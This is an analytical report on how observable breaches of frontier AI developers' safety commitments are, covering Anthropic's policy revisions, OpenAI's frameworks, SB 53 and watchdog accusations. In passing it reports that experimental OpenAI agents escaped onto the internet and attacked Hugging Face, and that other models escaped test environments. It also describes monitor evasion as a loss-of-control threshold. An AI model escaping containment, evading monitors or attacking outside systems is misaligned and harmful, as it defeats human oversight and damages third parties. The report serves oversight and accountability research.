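# Classifying AI developers' safety commitments by how observable their breaches are

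## What developers have promised and how outsiders might hold them to it

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds general-purpose AI models at the leading edge of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI. Since 2023 these companies have made public safety promises to publish certain documents, test their models for dangerous abilities before release, protect the models from theft, and keep control of how they use them in-house. A promise, or commitment, is a developer's public statement that it will or will not do a stated thing. A breach is conduct that falls short of the promise while the promise is in force. A developer that rewrites its promise before acting on the new wording has not breached anything, though people who relied on the old wording may feel just as let down.

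Most of these promises had no legal force when the companies made them, and many still have none. Whether a developer keeps them therefore depends a good deal on outsiders without privileged access to the company, such as customers, journalists, researchers, rivals and the general public. Outsiders can treat a developer worse in future if it breaks a promise, but they cannot fine it or inspect its offices.

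### Safety frameworks and system cards

Developers make most of their promises in safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangers they test for and what they will do if a model crosses a threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, dates the first frameworks to September 2023 in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Frameworks usually cover tests for severe risks, information security, safeguards on release and some arrangement for internal accountability. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, and say that most risk management in the industry remains voluntary.

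A typical framework centers on an if-then commitment: if a model has a certain capability, then certain protections must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are. A primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, gives an example in the spirit of the 2024 frameworks, in which the capability is advising a malicious person well enough to give him a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The developer may offer such a model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice. The developer must also guard the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy and run) well enough that a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model, or even store it.

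It is hard to tell whether a model has reached the threshold that triggers a commitment. The ideal experiment would have novices build real weapons with the model's help, which nobody can do, so developers use easier substitutes, most often sets of questions in chemistry and biology. A poor score suggests that the model is far from the threshold, although a dangerous model can also score poorly if the testing effort is weak. A good score leaves it unclear whether the model has reached the threshold.

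A system card, also called a model card, is a document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. It is the developer's own account of what it did for that model, whereas the framework is a statement made in advance about all models.

Developers' promises differ widely. In May 2024 a group of companies promised to publish a safety framework by a fixed date, the next AI summit, which France hosted in February 2025. In its framework, Google promises to test thoroughly, running evaluations whenever an update to a model brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", a line quoted in Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article presenting the findings of the Midas Project, a watchdog group. OpenAI gave assurances about internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that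 built it. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, a lawsuit from November 2026, the company told the public that it ran its experiments on unreleased models under strict control and with constant oversight.

### Where the promises come from

Developers' promises come from three main sources. In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments at the White House. They agreed, among other things, to internal and external security testing before release, according to the fact sheet preserved in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), part of an archive of AI laws and policies. The second source is the Seoul commitments of May 2024, which the British and South Korean governments announced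 16 companies had signed; METR counts four more since. These commitments go further than the White House ones. Under the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), signatories must name thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, explain how they will stay below them and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy a model if they cannot. They may change their approach later if they announce the change and give reasons. The third source, which contains most of the detail, is the developers' own frameworks: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google's Frontier Safety Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework.

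A company can benefit from promising to act well rather than simply doing so and keeping its options open. According to AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks AI companies' commitments, a company that announces a good action earns credit for it, becomes more likely to follow through, and puts some pressure on other companies to do the same. A developer that has earned this credit could lose it by breaking its promise.

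### Legal backing since January 2026

California has turned some of these promises into legal duties. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must cover ten topics, including risk thresholds, the use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model, and can do so in a system card. A developer that fails to follow its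 own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it.

The duty to comply is unusual because California's legislators wrote hardly any safety standards of their own and instead made each company's own framework binding. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), the state trusts companies to design the safeguards because they hold most of the technical expertise, and it gives public bodies the means to check what the companies claim. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also treats as a way of holding developers to their safety commitments.

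How much this adds is debatable. A developer can still weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It can also choose which of its promises the law covers. Gallagher reports that, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate, thinner document to satisfy the statute and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped that policy's central promise to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. If Gallagher is right about the two documents, the penalty does not cover the strongest promises of the company with the strongest reputation for safety.

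The penalty is small, too. Gallagher compares it with Anthropic's revenue, which in early 2026 was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year. At that rate the company takes in $1 million in under half an hour. Several violations would add up to more, and a lawsuit costs a company more than the fine. The law firm Steptoe, advising clients on the act, mentions both the penalties and the possible loss of goodwill among AI users. Unlike a fine, loss of goodwill also works for promises that no statute covers.

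Even when a commitment is a legal duty, people can dispute whether a developer has broken it. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) called the case a possible first test of the law. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

### Enforcement without a court

Game theorists distinguish between people who deal with each other once and people who expect to deal again. In a single encounter, someone who has already received what he wanted has no selfish reason to keep his side of the bargain. A plumber who hopes for more work on the same street has a reason to keep his, even if no customer would sue him. Repeated-game enforcement relies on the same incentive for AI developers. The prospect that others will treat a developer worse later deters it from a breach now, without a court or regulator.

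A developer stands to gain something by breaking a promise, but if it does, outsiders notice and later withdraw something it values. The developer foresees this and keeps its promise if the loss would be bigger than the gain. When this mechanism works well, nobody sees it working, because outsiders never have to carry out the threat.

Companies can gain from breaking these commitments, because a company that stops to test for another month, or holds back a model that has crossed a threshold, falls behind competitors that do neither. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, wrote in a passage quoted by Gallagher that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable calls under that pressure, but he is describing a temptation to bend the judgement that outsiders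 are worst placed to check.

In a hypothetical case, skipping a month of tests would earn a developer an extra $50 million, and customers who found out would take away business worth $150 million over the next few years. If customers are certain to find out, skipping the tests would lose the developer $100 million overall, so it runs them. If there is only a one in five chance that they find out, the expected loss of business is $30 million, which is less than the $50 million gain, so skipping the tests is profitable. If they would never find out, the amount of business they would take away makes no difference to the developer's decision.

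To hold a developer to a commitment, outsiders have to notice a breach and be willing to act on it, even though acting usually requires some sacrifice. The developer also has to care about the future. A company that expects to win a decisive lead within a year or two may not care much what its customers think afterwards.

### Who could punish, and with what

A large business that buys access to a model can decline to renew or ask for stricter terms, and individual users can cancel their subscriptions. But a customer who leaves the best model on the market has to use a worse one, and each customer may reasonably think that their own departure will change nothing. A threat to leave is probably most credible when a rival offers something about as good.

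Staff can withdraw their labour. Skilled researchers are hard to replace, and a company known for breaking promises may find it harder to recruit them. Staff are not strictly outsiders, which helps because some of them know whether the company ran the tests. But these people often hold shares in the company and may have signed confidentiality agreements, so they may not act on a breach they know about.

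Developers need enormous amounts of capital to train new models, and investors can withhold it. It is much less clear that investors would use this power in favour of safety. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued in July 2024, in a passage that Gallagher cites, that the investors and computing suppliers behind billion-dollar training runs will not tolerate safety commitments that interfere with returns. On that view, investors are more likely to punish a developer for keeping an expensive promise than for breaking it. They would oppose a breach only once it threatened their money, for example through lost customers or a lawsuit, so their threat to withhold capital depends largely on whether customers or litigants would act.

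Rivals can punish a developer that breaks a safety commitment by relaxing their own precautions. AI Lab Watch suggests that where a precaution would hurt a company that took it alone, each company should promise to take it if the others do, and explain what assurance it would need from them. A company that defects then loses the benefit of the others' caution. The threat is credible because competition already pushes rivals to relax their precautions. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, defended the change to its policy by saying that it could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". But this punishment falls partly on the public, which is then exposed to two careless developers instead of one.

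Governments have the most to withdraw, largely because they have so far let developers write their own safety rules. In November 2026 a California state report recommended that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline standards and gain the power to order the shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency. These proposals are not yet law, and the Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), links them to a run of incidents in which models escaped their test environments, not to broken promises as such. In March 2026, by contrast, the White House recommended overriding state AI laws and, according to Gallagher, proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks in their place. Lawsuits, such as the one California filed in November, are ordinary law enforcement, whereas the repeated game concerns how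 much a government trusts the developer's word the next time.

Journalists and watchdog groups have little to withdraw, but they supply the news that the others need to act on their threats. On the day of the summit in France, anyone could look up whether a company had published its framework. Outsiders can only infer how hard Google tested an updated model from what it chose to release. The California complaint alleges that during OpenAI's internal experiments, agents running on experimental models got out onto the internet in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. It also alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of this only when Hugging Face told it. If the agents had attacked nobody, the public would probably have heard nothing about the state of the company's oversight. Even the attorney general, who has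 subpoena power, alleges that OpenAI sent him little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted messages, as reported by Johnson (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. What happens to the threat of future punishment when the people who would have to carry it out cannot tell whether the developer broke its promise?

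## What makes a breach observable

The threat of losing trust or customers can deter a breach only if outsiders can distinguish a developer that kept its promise from one that broke it. We can test this by comparing what outsiders would see of two companies that are alike except that one keeps a certain promise and the other breaks it. They might see a document, a model's behaviour, a news story about a theft, or nothing. A signal is any observation whose probability may depend on whether the company kept its promise.

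A breach is observable to the extent that outsiders see something different when a company breaks a commitment than when it keeps it. If a company promises to publish a safety framework by a certain date, outsiders can check on that date whether the framework is on its website. A promise to test models thoroughly is harder to check. A company that tests carelessly is more likely to release a model that embarrasses it within a week, but this also happens to careful companies, and careless ones sometimes avoid it. If a company promises that only a few engineers can copy its models' weights, but hundreds can, its customers get the same product and read the same announcements as they would if it had kept the promise.

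### The three classes

These examples correspond to three classes of breach. Let K(s) be the probability that outsiders see signal s if the company keeps its promise, and B(s) the probability if it breaks the promise.

- A breach is publicly checkable if practically no signal can occur under both K and B. Whatever outsiders see settles the matter.
- A breach is noisily signalled if K and B differ but overlap. Some signals are likelier after a breach, but the same signals also come from companies that kept their word.
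- A breach is hidden if K(s) = B(s) for every signal s. Outsiders can study the signals as long as they like and will know no more than when they started.

The classes apply to breaches rather than promises, because a company can often break one promise in several ways. A company that promised to publish its test results might publish nothing, which anyone can check, or publish a report that leaves out the worst result, which readers can't detect.

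The class also depends on who is looking and for how long. Employees can see much that customers can't. Perfectly hidden breaches are probably rare, since an employee may talk or something may go wrong in public, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Strictly speaking, even a small chance of such exposure makes a breach noisily signalled. It still makes sense to call the breach hidden when that chance is too small for outsiders to act on, because until the leak or accident happens, they are in the same position as if there were no chance.

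No published work on AI commitments appears to sort them this way. The sorting applies distinctions from the theory of imperfect monitoring, a branch of game theory about people who deal with each other repeatedly but can't directly see what the others do. The closest work in the AI literature is on audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim or commitment is true, and describes a top level of assurance at which an auditor's conclusions hold up even if the company takes every opportunity to deceive. Its assurance levels measure how sure auditors can be once the company has let them in, whereas the three classes describe what outsiders see.

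### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists classify goods in a similar way. In 1970, Phillip Nelson distinguished between search goods, whose quality a buyer can judge before paying, and experience goods, whose quality the buyer learns by using them. A dress is a search good because the buyer can try it on, and a can of tuna is an experience good. In 1973, Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality a buyer can't judge even after using them, unless he gets expensive extra information. One of their examples was the removal of an appendix. The patient feels the same afterwards whether or not the appendix was diseased, so he can't judge from his recovery whether he needed the operation.

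Outsiders can't detect a hidden breach just by using the model. Someone who has used an AI model every day for a year has learned a lot about how well it writes code, but that experience doesn't show them who can copy its weights.

The comparison works less well for noisy signals, because Nelson's distinction is about when a buyer finds out the quality of a product, and noise may prevent him from ever finding out for certain. Eating tuna reveals how it tastes, but someone who has watched a developer through three embarrassing releases may still not know whether it skimped on its tests. Poor safety can also harm people other than the buyer. A stolen model could harm millions of people who never paid for it, so customers have less reason to investigate than the size of the danger would suggest.

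### Observable is not the same as provable

Economists who study contracts distinguish what people can observe from what they could prove to a judge. A regular at a restaurant may be quite sure that the cooking has got worse. He couldn't win a lawsuit about it, but he can eat somewhere else. Repeated-game enforcement works the same way, in that a business customer who thinks an AI developer has become careless can decline to renew the contract without having to prove it.

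Conversely, an attorney general with subpoena power might establish from internal access logs that a company left its weights unprotected, even though no customer had noticed. California's penalty for violating a safety framework depends on this kind of proof. A court's finding would also be public, so it could allow customers and staff to act on a breach that had been hidden.

The difference between the standards of proof that customers and courts apply matters most when the evidence of a breach is noisy. A run of bad incidents may drive away some of a developer's customers even if it falls well short of what a court would need. But because customers require less proof, they will sometimes punish a company that did nothing wrong.

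Contract theorists usually call a fact "verifiable" if a court could establish it. Writers on AI policy use the same word for almost any kind of checking, including audits, so "provable in court" is less ambiguous.

### What a checkable breach requires

A promise has to be worded precisely enough that people who agree on the facts also agree on whether the company kept it. The commitments that companies made at the White House in 2023 often fall short of this. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and scored the 16 companies that had signed by July 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, about 76%, and the team names ambiguous wording as a core source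 of the disagreements, along with the uneven detail of the companies' documents.

One indicator is whether the company protects children. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting the sexual exploitation of children there. It is hard to tell from the text of the commitment whether a company that does both has kept it. Wang and colleagues recommend that a commitment state what evidence would count as fulfilling it.

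Small differences in scope can decide whether a promise applies. In July 2023 the companies limited the commitments that mention particular models to models more powerful than any then on the market. A company that stayed behind the leaders could have released new models for years without having to report on them. The later text, preserved in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, sets the threshold at the company's own best existing model instead.

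A breach is also difficult to observe if the developer decides afterwards what an ambiguous commitment meant. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from May 2025 to February 2026, the company resolved unintended ambiguities according to the judgement of its chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy.

However precisely a commitment is worded, outsiders can observe a breach only if the conduct leaves a trace they can find. Anthropic's first policy set a precise schedule, calling for evaluations every three months. In October 2024, on the web page where it records changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had finished its latest round three days late and that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. The missing techniques might matter, though the delay hardly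 does. Outsiders learned of both lapses only because the company reviewed its own conduct and published the result.

Inspecting a company's products often won't reveal a breach. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a report on how states could check each other's compliance, points out that inspecting public AI products would not reveal large deployments that are not public, such as unsafe use of models in research. Breaches of companies' promises about internal deployment are hard to observe for the same reason.

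The public can check only part of what some statements cover. In February 2026, Anthropic set a public goal, which it does not treat as a hard commitment. It aimed, by January 1, 2027, to find jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) at least as well as the combined participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company reached the goal on October 6, 2026, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it ran between April and September. Anyone can check that the announcement came before the deadline, but the finding that the system did as well as the bounty participants is Anthropic's own.

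Finally, many outsiders have to see the trace, and each has to know that the others see it too. A customer who alone discovers a breach can leave, but losing one customer costs the company little, and he can't expect others to leave over a breach they haven't heard about. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy included a promise to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protections than the company's standard ones. The wording is clear enough, and a notice leaves a record. But if Anthropic had failed to send one, the public would have had no way to know, and the officials might not have known to expect one.

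Even a public announcement can leave outsiders with different ideas of what a company has said. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay announcing a delay. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that the company was holding back the public release of its latest model for six weeks and limiting its use by employees. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, published the same day, reported that the company had pushed back the training of its next-generation model by at least six weeks. Anthropic may well have done both. But readers of the two articles would look for different things in January to check whether the company had done what it announced.

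### Promises with an "if" in them

A developer breaks an if-then commitment ("if the model crosses threshold X, apply safeguard Y") only if the model has crossed the threshold and the safeguard is missing. Outsiders have to establish both facts, so they are no more likely to establish the breach than to establish the harder of the two. If they have a 90% chance of noticing a missing safeguard but only a 10% chance of learning that the model has crossed the threshold, they will catch at most one breach in ten.

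It is easier to show that a developer kept a conditional promise than that it broke one, because a breach requires both that the model crossed the threshold and that the safeguard was missing. If everyone can see that the safeguard is in place, the developer has kept its promise whether or not the model crossed the threshold. Anthropic has made use of this by applying safeguards when it could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold.

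In many frameworks the threshold is the harder part to observe, even for the developer. In a post explaining why it rewrote its policy, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" around biological weapons. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but those results don't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are already available by the time such studies finish.

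Version 2.2 of the policy dealt with this uncertainty by requiring Anthropic to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough away. This rule is more cautious, and the company can apply it even when the science is inconclusive. But compliance is harder for outsiders to check, because it depends on what the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer found convincing. Researchers with access to the model could at least try to determine whether it had crossed a threshold.

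Anthropic ran into the limits of this rule with Claude Opus 4.6. In February 2026 the company concluded that the model could not do the work of an entry-level researcher, an ability that would have required Anthropic to make a detailed case that the risks were under control. But it admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6. That condition is much easier to check than the original threshold, because outsiders can roughly compare two models that are both on the market.

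Other conditions are even harder for outsiders to check. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in February 2026 contains promises that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. To catch it breaking this promise, outsiders would need to know how capable Anthropic's unreleased models are, what it knows about its rivals' unreleased models, and how good its safety argument is. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether the condition holds. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, remarks in passing that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. Outsiders cannot directly observe whether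 Anthropic believes this.

A developer can make a conditional promise much easier to check by making the condition public. Gallagher describes two examples. OpenAI itself classified GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in cybersecurity, so people could argue only about what its framework then required. xAI tied the release of its models to their score on an honesty test, and a company can publish such a score for others to try to reproduce. But a developer has a reason not to announce that a condition has been met if it expects the announcement to trigger a burdensome safeguard. Karnofsky described this pressure at Anthropic.

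### When a company changes the promise first

Outsiders sometimes see a company abandon a promise and still disagree about whether that was a breach. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to pause the scaling of its models, or delay their release, whenever it couldn't keep up with the safety procedures those models required. Anthropic's statement *Responsible Capability Scaling* called this commitment perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy. Version 2.2 kept a form of it. If a model in training became as capable as one that needed stronger security, Anthropic would pause the training until that security was in place. Version 3.0, which replaced this policy on February 24, 2026, dropped the pause commitment.

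Anthropic's main reason was that one company can't keep the world safe by pausing alone. If a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen. It also cited ambiguous thresholds, a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards that a single company might be unable to build.

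The removal was not a breach in the sense used here, because version 2.2 set out how the policy could change. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would propose a revision, the board would approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust (an outside body that Anthropic consults on policy changes), and the company would publish the new text and log the differences. Anthropic had also promised to publish a new version before it took effect, but version 3.0 was announced and took effect on the same day, so the dates alone don't show that it did. Version 3.0 allows publication on the day a new version takes effect.

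The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such commitments by AI companies worthless. They have a point, because the pause commitment was valuable for covering a future situation in which pausing would be expensive. If a company can withdraw such a promise as that situation approaches, the promise gives little assurance to people who rely on it.

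Williams and Freund are more sympathetic in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI. They note that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard it already had, and that the commitment was never as firm as it sounded. Since October 2024, a footnote had allowed the company to lower its requirements if another developer was passing a threshold without equivalent measures. But they write that Anthropic gave the impression that the pause was binding and failed to correct people who believed it was.

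The two sides hardly disagree about what happened, because Anthropic published the old text, the new text and its reasons. Outsiders could therefore decide to punish a developer simply for weakening a promise, and they would seldom have trouble detecting it. It would have been much harder to see whether Anthropic had broken the old policy by training a model past a threshold without the required security.

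If outsiders punish an open revision as harshly as a breach they have caught, a developer that can no longer keep its promise is better off leaving the words on its website and quietly ignoring them, or concluding that its model hasn't crossed the threshold after all. Williams and Freund similarly argue that if Anthropic had kept the commitment and later relied on the footnote, it would have been tempted to claim that its own addition to the risk was small even if it wasn't. They prefer an open revision to a promise that the company won't follow in practice.

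If a company faces no penalty for revising its commitments, it can make any promise and drop it before having to keep it. Outsiders probably need to penalize open revisions somewhat and concealed breaches clearly more. The difference has to be large enough to offset the greater chance that a concealed breach will go unnoticed.

Anthropic has revised the policy several more times since February. In version 3.1 it made clear that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, and the delay Amodei announced in November looks like a use of that freedom. According to Nolan, Amodei described the decision as proactive rather than a response to an incident. If the company had not delayed, outsiders would have found it very hard to accuse it of breaking a promise.

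### Sorting the White House commitments

The eight commitments from 2023 cover most of what developers have promised since, so they are a useful test of the three classes. The classification below is this report's own judgement, as neither the White House nor Wang and colleagues sorted the commitments this way.

| Commitment | What outsiders would see after a breach | Class of the breach |
|---|---|---|
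| 1. Have internal and external testers probe models for dangers | Thin test results and perhaps more trouble after release, both of which also happen to careful companies | Noisily signalled |
| 2. Share information about risks with other companies and governments | Whether the company belongs to a forum for sharing, but not what it tells the other members | Hidden, except for membership |
| 3. Protect unreleased model weights from thieves and insiders | Nothing, unless a theft becomes public | Hidden |
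| 4. Reward outsiders who report flaws | No bounty or prize that covers the company's AI systems | Publicly checkable |
| 5. Help users recognise AI-generated audio and images | Files without a mark, or marks that are easy to remove | Publicly checkable if there is no mark; noisily signalled if the mark is weak |
| 6. Publish reports on each major model's abilities, limits and safety tests | No report, or a report with gaps; a false report looks like a true one | Publicly checkable if the report is missing; hidden if it is false |
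| 7. Prioritise research on risks to society | Fewer papers or a smaller team, which can have other causes | Noisily signalled at best, because the wording is so vague |
| 8. Use AI to help with society's greatest challenges | Few or no public projects | Publicly checkable only if the company does nothing at all |

Some of these classifications are debatable. The public could go for years without a signal that the third commitment had been breached, because someone who steals a model's weights has good reasons to keep quiet, and the company may not notice the theft or may not disclose it. Still, one could describe such a breach as noisily signalled, since poor security makes a theft more likely.

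It is unclear which of the commitments are still in force. The companies intended them to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues took effect. California's SB 53 now covers the security of unreleased weights and the publication of risk assessments, at least for the largest developers, so a company could argue that its promises on these subjects have expired. The White House text doesn't name anyone to decide whether they have.

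### What a score of zero means

The study by Wang and colleagues is the most detailed check of whether companies kept these commitments, and its headline results look bad. The companies scored 52% on average, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. The average for model weight security was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A company got a point if the researchers found public documents from the company itself, dating from before the end of 2024, that were sufficient to show it had done what the indicator described. Otherwise it got a zero. A company that says nothing about its security therefore gets a zero for security, however good or bad that security is, and only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, included a general promise to publish. So the scores don't show that 11 companies broke their promise to protect their models.

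Companies have a legitimate reason to say little about their defences, since a detailed description could help a thief. The commitment also made little sense for some of the 11. Wang and colleagues note that several signatories mostly don't develop their own models. The commitment covers only proprietary and unreleased weights, and Meta, which also scored zero, was giving away the weights of its main models at the time.

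A company's silence about its security is probably only weak evidence that the security is poor, because a careless company can write a reassuring paragraph about security as easily as a careful one can. It is still some evidence. At least one company documented each of the three security practices that the study looked for, so a company can evidently disclose something without giving its defences away. A company with good security would presumably like the credit, so one that stays silent may have nothing good to report.

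For the same reason, a point doesn't show that a company kept its promise. The researchers left out leaks, press reports and outside analyses, and they gave credit for a step in the right direction even when the company also acted against it. These choices make the comparison between companies fairer, since each company controls what it publishes, but they also mean that the scores measure disclosure.

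How much we can infer from a score of zero depends on the commitment. Half of the companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. A company that offers a bounty has good reason to advertise it, because a bounty nobody has heard of attracts no reports. Some companies run theirs by invitation only, but a zero is still fairly good evidence that a company had no bounty for its AI systems.

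A zero on public reporting comes closest to showing a breach, because the missing document is what the company promised. Wang and colleagues credited only five of the 16 companies with reporting the safety evaluations of their main model. The other 11 did not necessarily all break their commitment. The researchers may have missed a document, the model may have fallen outside the scope of the commitments, and companies could withhold results on dangerous capabilities that it would be irresponsible to publish. But anyone who doubts a zero can look for the report.

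## Promises whose breach anyone can check

Outsiders should find it easiest to punish breaches of promises about documents, their dates and their contents. But in most disputes so far, the two sides have agreed about what the company did and argued about what it had promised.

### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second safety framework alongside its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) says the new framework addresses specific legal obligations, including those under SB 53, while the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to severe risks. The new framework covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. OpenAI grades models from tier 1 to tier 3. A model at tier 2 for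 loss of control can reliably evade detection, even by monitors that read its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers).

The Midas Project then looked for these tiers in OpenAI's system cards. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the group found none for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September, and accused the company of at least three violations of SB 53. The missing loss-of-control assessment looked especially bad because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that July.

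The missing tiers are a breach only if OpenAI promised to assign them, and its written commitment is weaker than Forlini's account of it. Forlini describes a commitment to assess each new model in all four categories and assign it a tier in each. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to estimating risks with tiers only "where appropriate and practicable". The framework has no table of tiers for harmful manipulation, so nobody could have given a model a tier in that category. It also describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. Its firmest statement about tiers is that OpenAI reviews them for each category when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk, and that review takes place inside the company.

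OpenAI promises to document the results of its risk assessments in a report on each model and to "publish details of these assessments in system cards or in other reporting" at launch. The framework contains no promise to publish the tiers themselves, so the company could release extensive test results on loss of control, leave out the tier, and still keep its promise as written.

A better charge is that OpenAI published no details of a loss-of-control assessment. OpenAI says it currently estimates the severity and probability of three risks, including loss of control, so an assessment should exist. But the alignment section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a honeypot evaluation, which gives a model a tempting opportunity to misbehave. OpenAI could say that the section's results are the details it promised. A critic could reply that a set of behavioural tests isn't an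 estimate of how likely or how severe a loss of control would be. The critic's argument seems stronger, but the breach is much less clear than "the tiers are missing" suggests.

OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it had complied, and pointed to the Preparedness Framework. It had graded the new models under that framework and put Astra in the highest category for cybersecurity. A reader could probably match that grade to tier 3 of the new framework, since both describe a model that can carry out advanced attacks on its own. There is no grade to match for loss of control because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess it.

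Publishing the tiers would show outsiders how dangerous OpenAI thought a model was, but not what the company then had to do about it. Forlini reports that OpenAI committed itself to different safeguards at each tier, but the framework contains no such list. OpenAI says only that it fits its safeguards to a model's capability and won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable.

OpenAI could easily add a line with the tiers to each system card, and Forlini found no clear reason why it hadn't. Its staff may have kept using a format built around the older framework, or the company may not have wanted to assign a tier to loss of control when it had lost control of its agents a few weeks earlier.

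The Midas Project could make this accusation without inside access. On its public dashboard, Watchtower, it tracks how AI companies change their safety policies and where it thinks they have violated them. Most of the work is comparing long documents, which few customers would do themselves. Much of what the public knows about these disputes comes from this one small group. Because it is a critic of the companies, its reading of a promise needs checking against the text as much as the companies' readings do.

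### Missed deadlines

A promise with a deadline leaves less room for dispute about whether it was kept. xAI had signed the Seoul commitments, so its safety framework was due by the French summit of February 2025. According to Gallagher, xAI published a draft that month that consisted largely of placeholders, and a more complete version in August, six months late. The draft would have been enough if xAI had promised only to publish a document, but the signatories had also agreed to name risk thresholds. Anyone who opened the draft could see that its placeholders did not do this.

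xAI was not the only signatory with something missing. METR lists twelve developers with published frontier safety policies, while 20 companies have signed the commitments, so at least eight signatories are not on the list. Some of the eight may have published documents that METR doesn't count as policies of this kind. Still, the list gives outsiders a short set of names to ask about, and they can get that far without knowing anything about what happens inside the companies.

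Google's delay in documenting Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 shows that a breach is harder to establish when the promise has no deadline. Google opened the model to the public in late March without a model card and published a short one in mid-April. Its White House commitment to report on major models set no deadline for the reports. Google said that the March release was experimental and that documentation would follow when the model became generally available. In an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI in August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google maintained that it was keeping them.

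Anyone could see that the card came weeks after the model. It was late only if making an experimental model available to everyone counts as a release. It probably should count, since the public faces the same risks whatever the company calls the model. A promise to publish the card "on the day any member of the public can first use the model" would have avoided this dispute.

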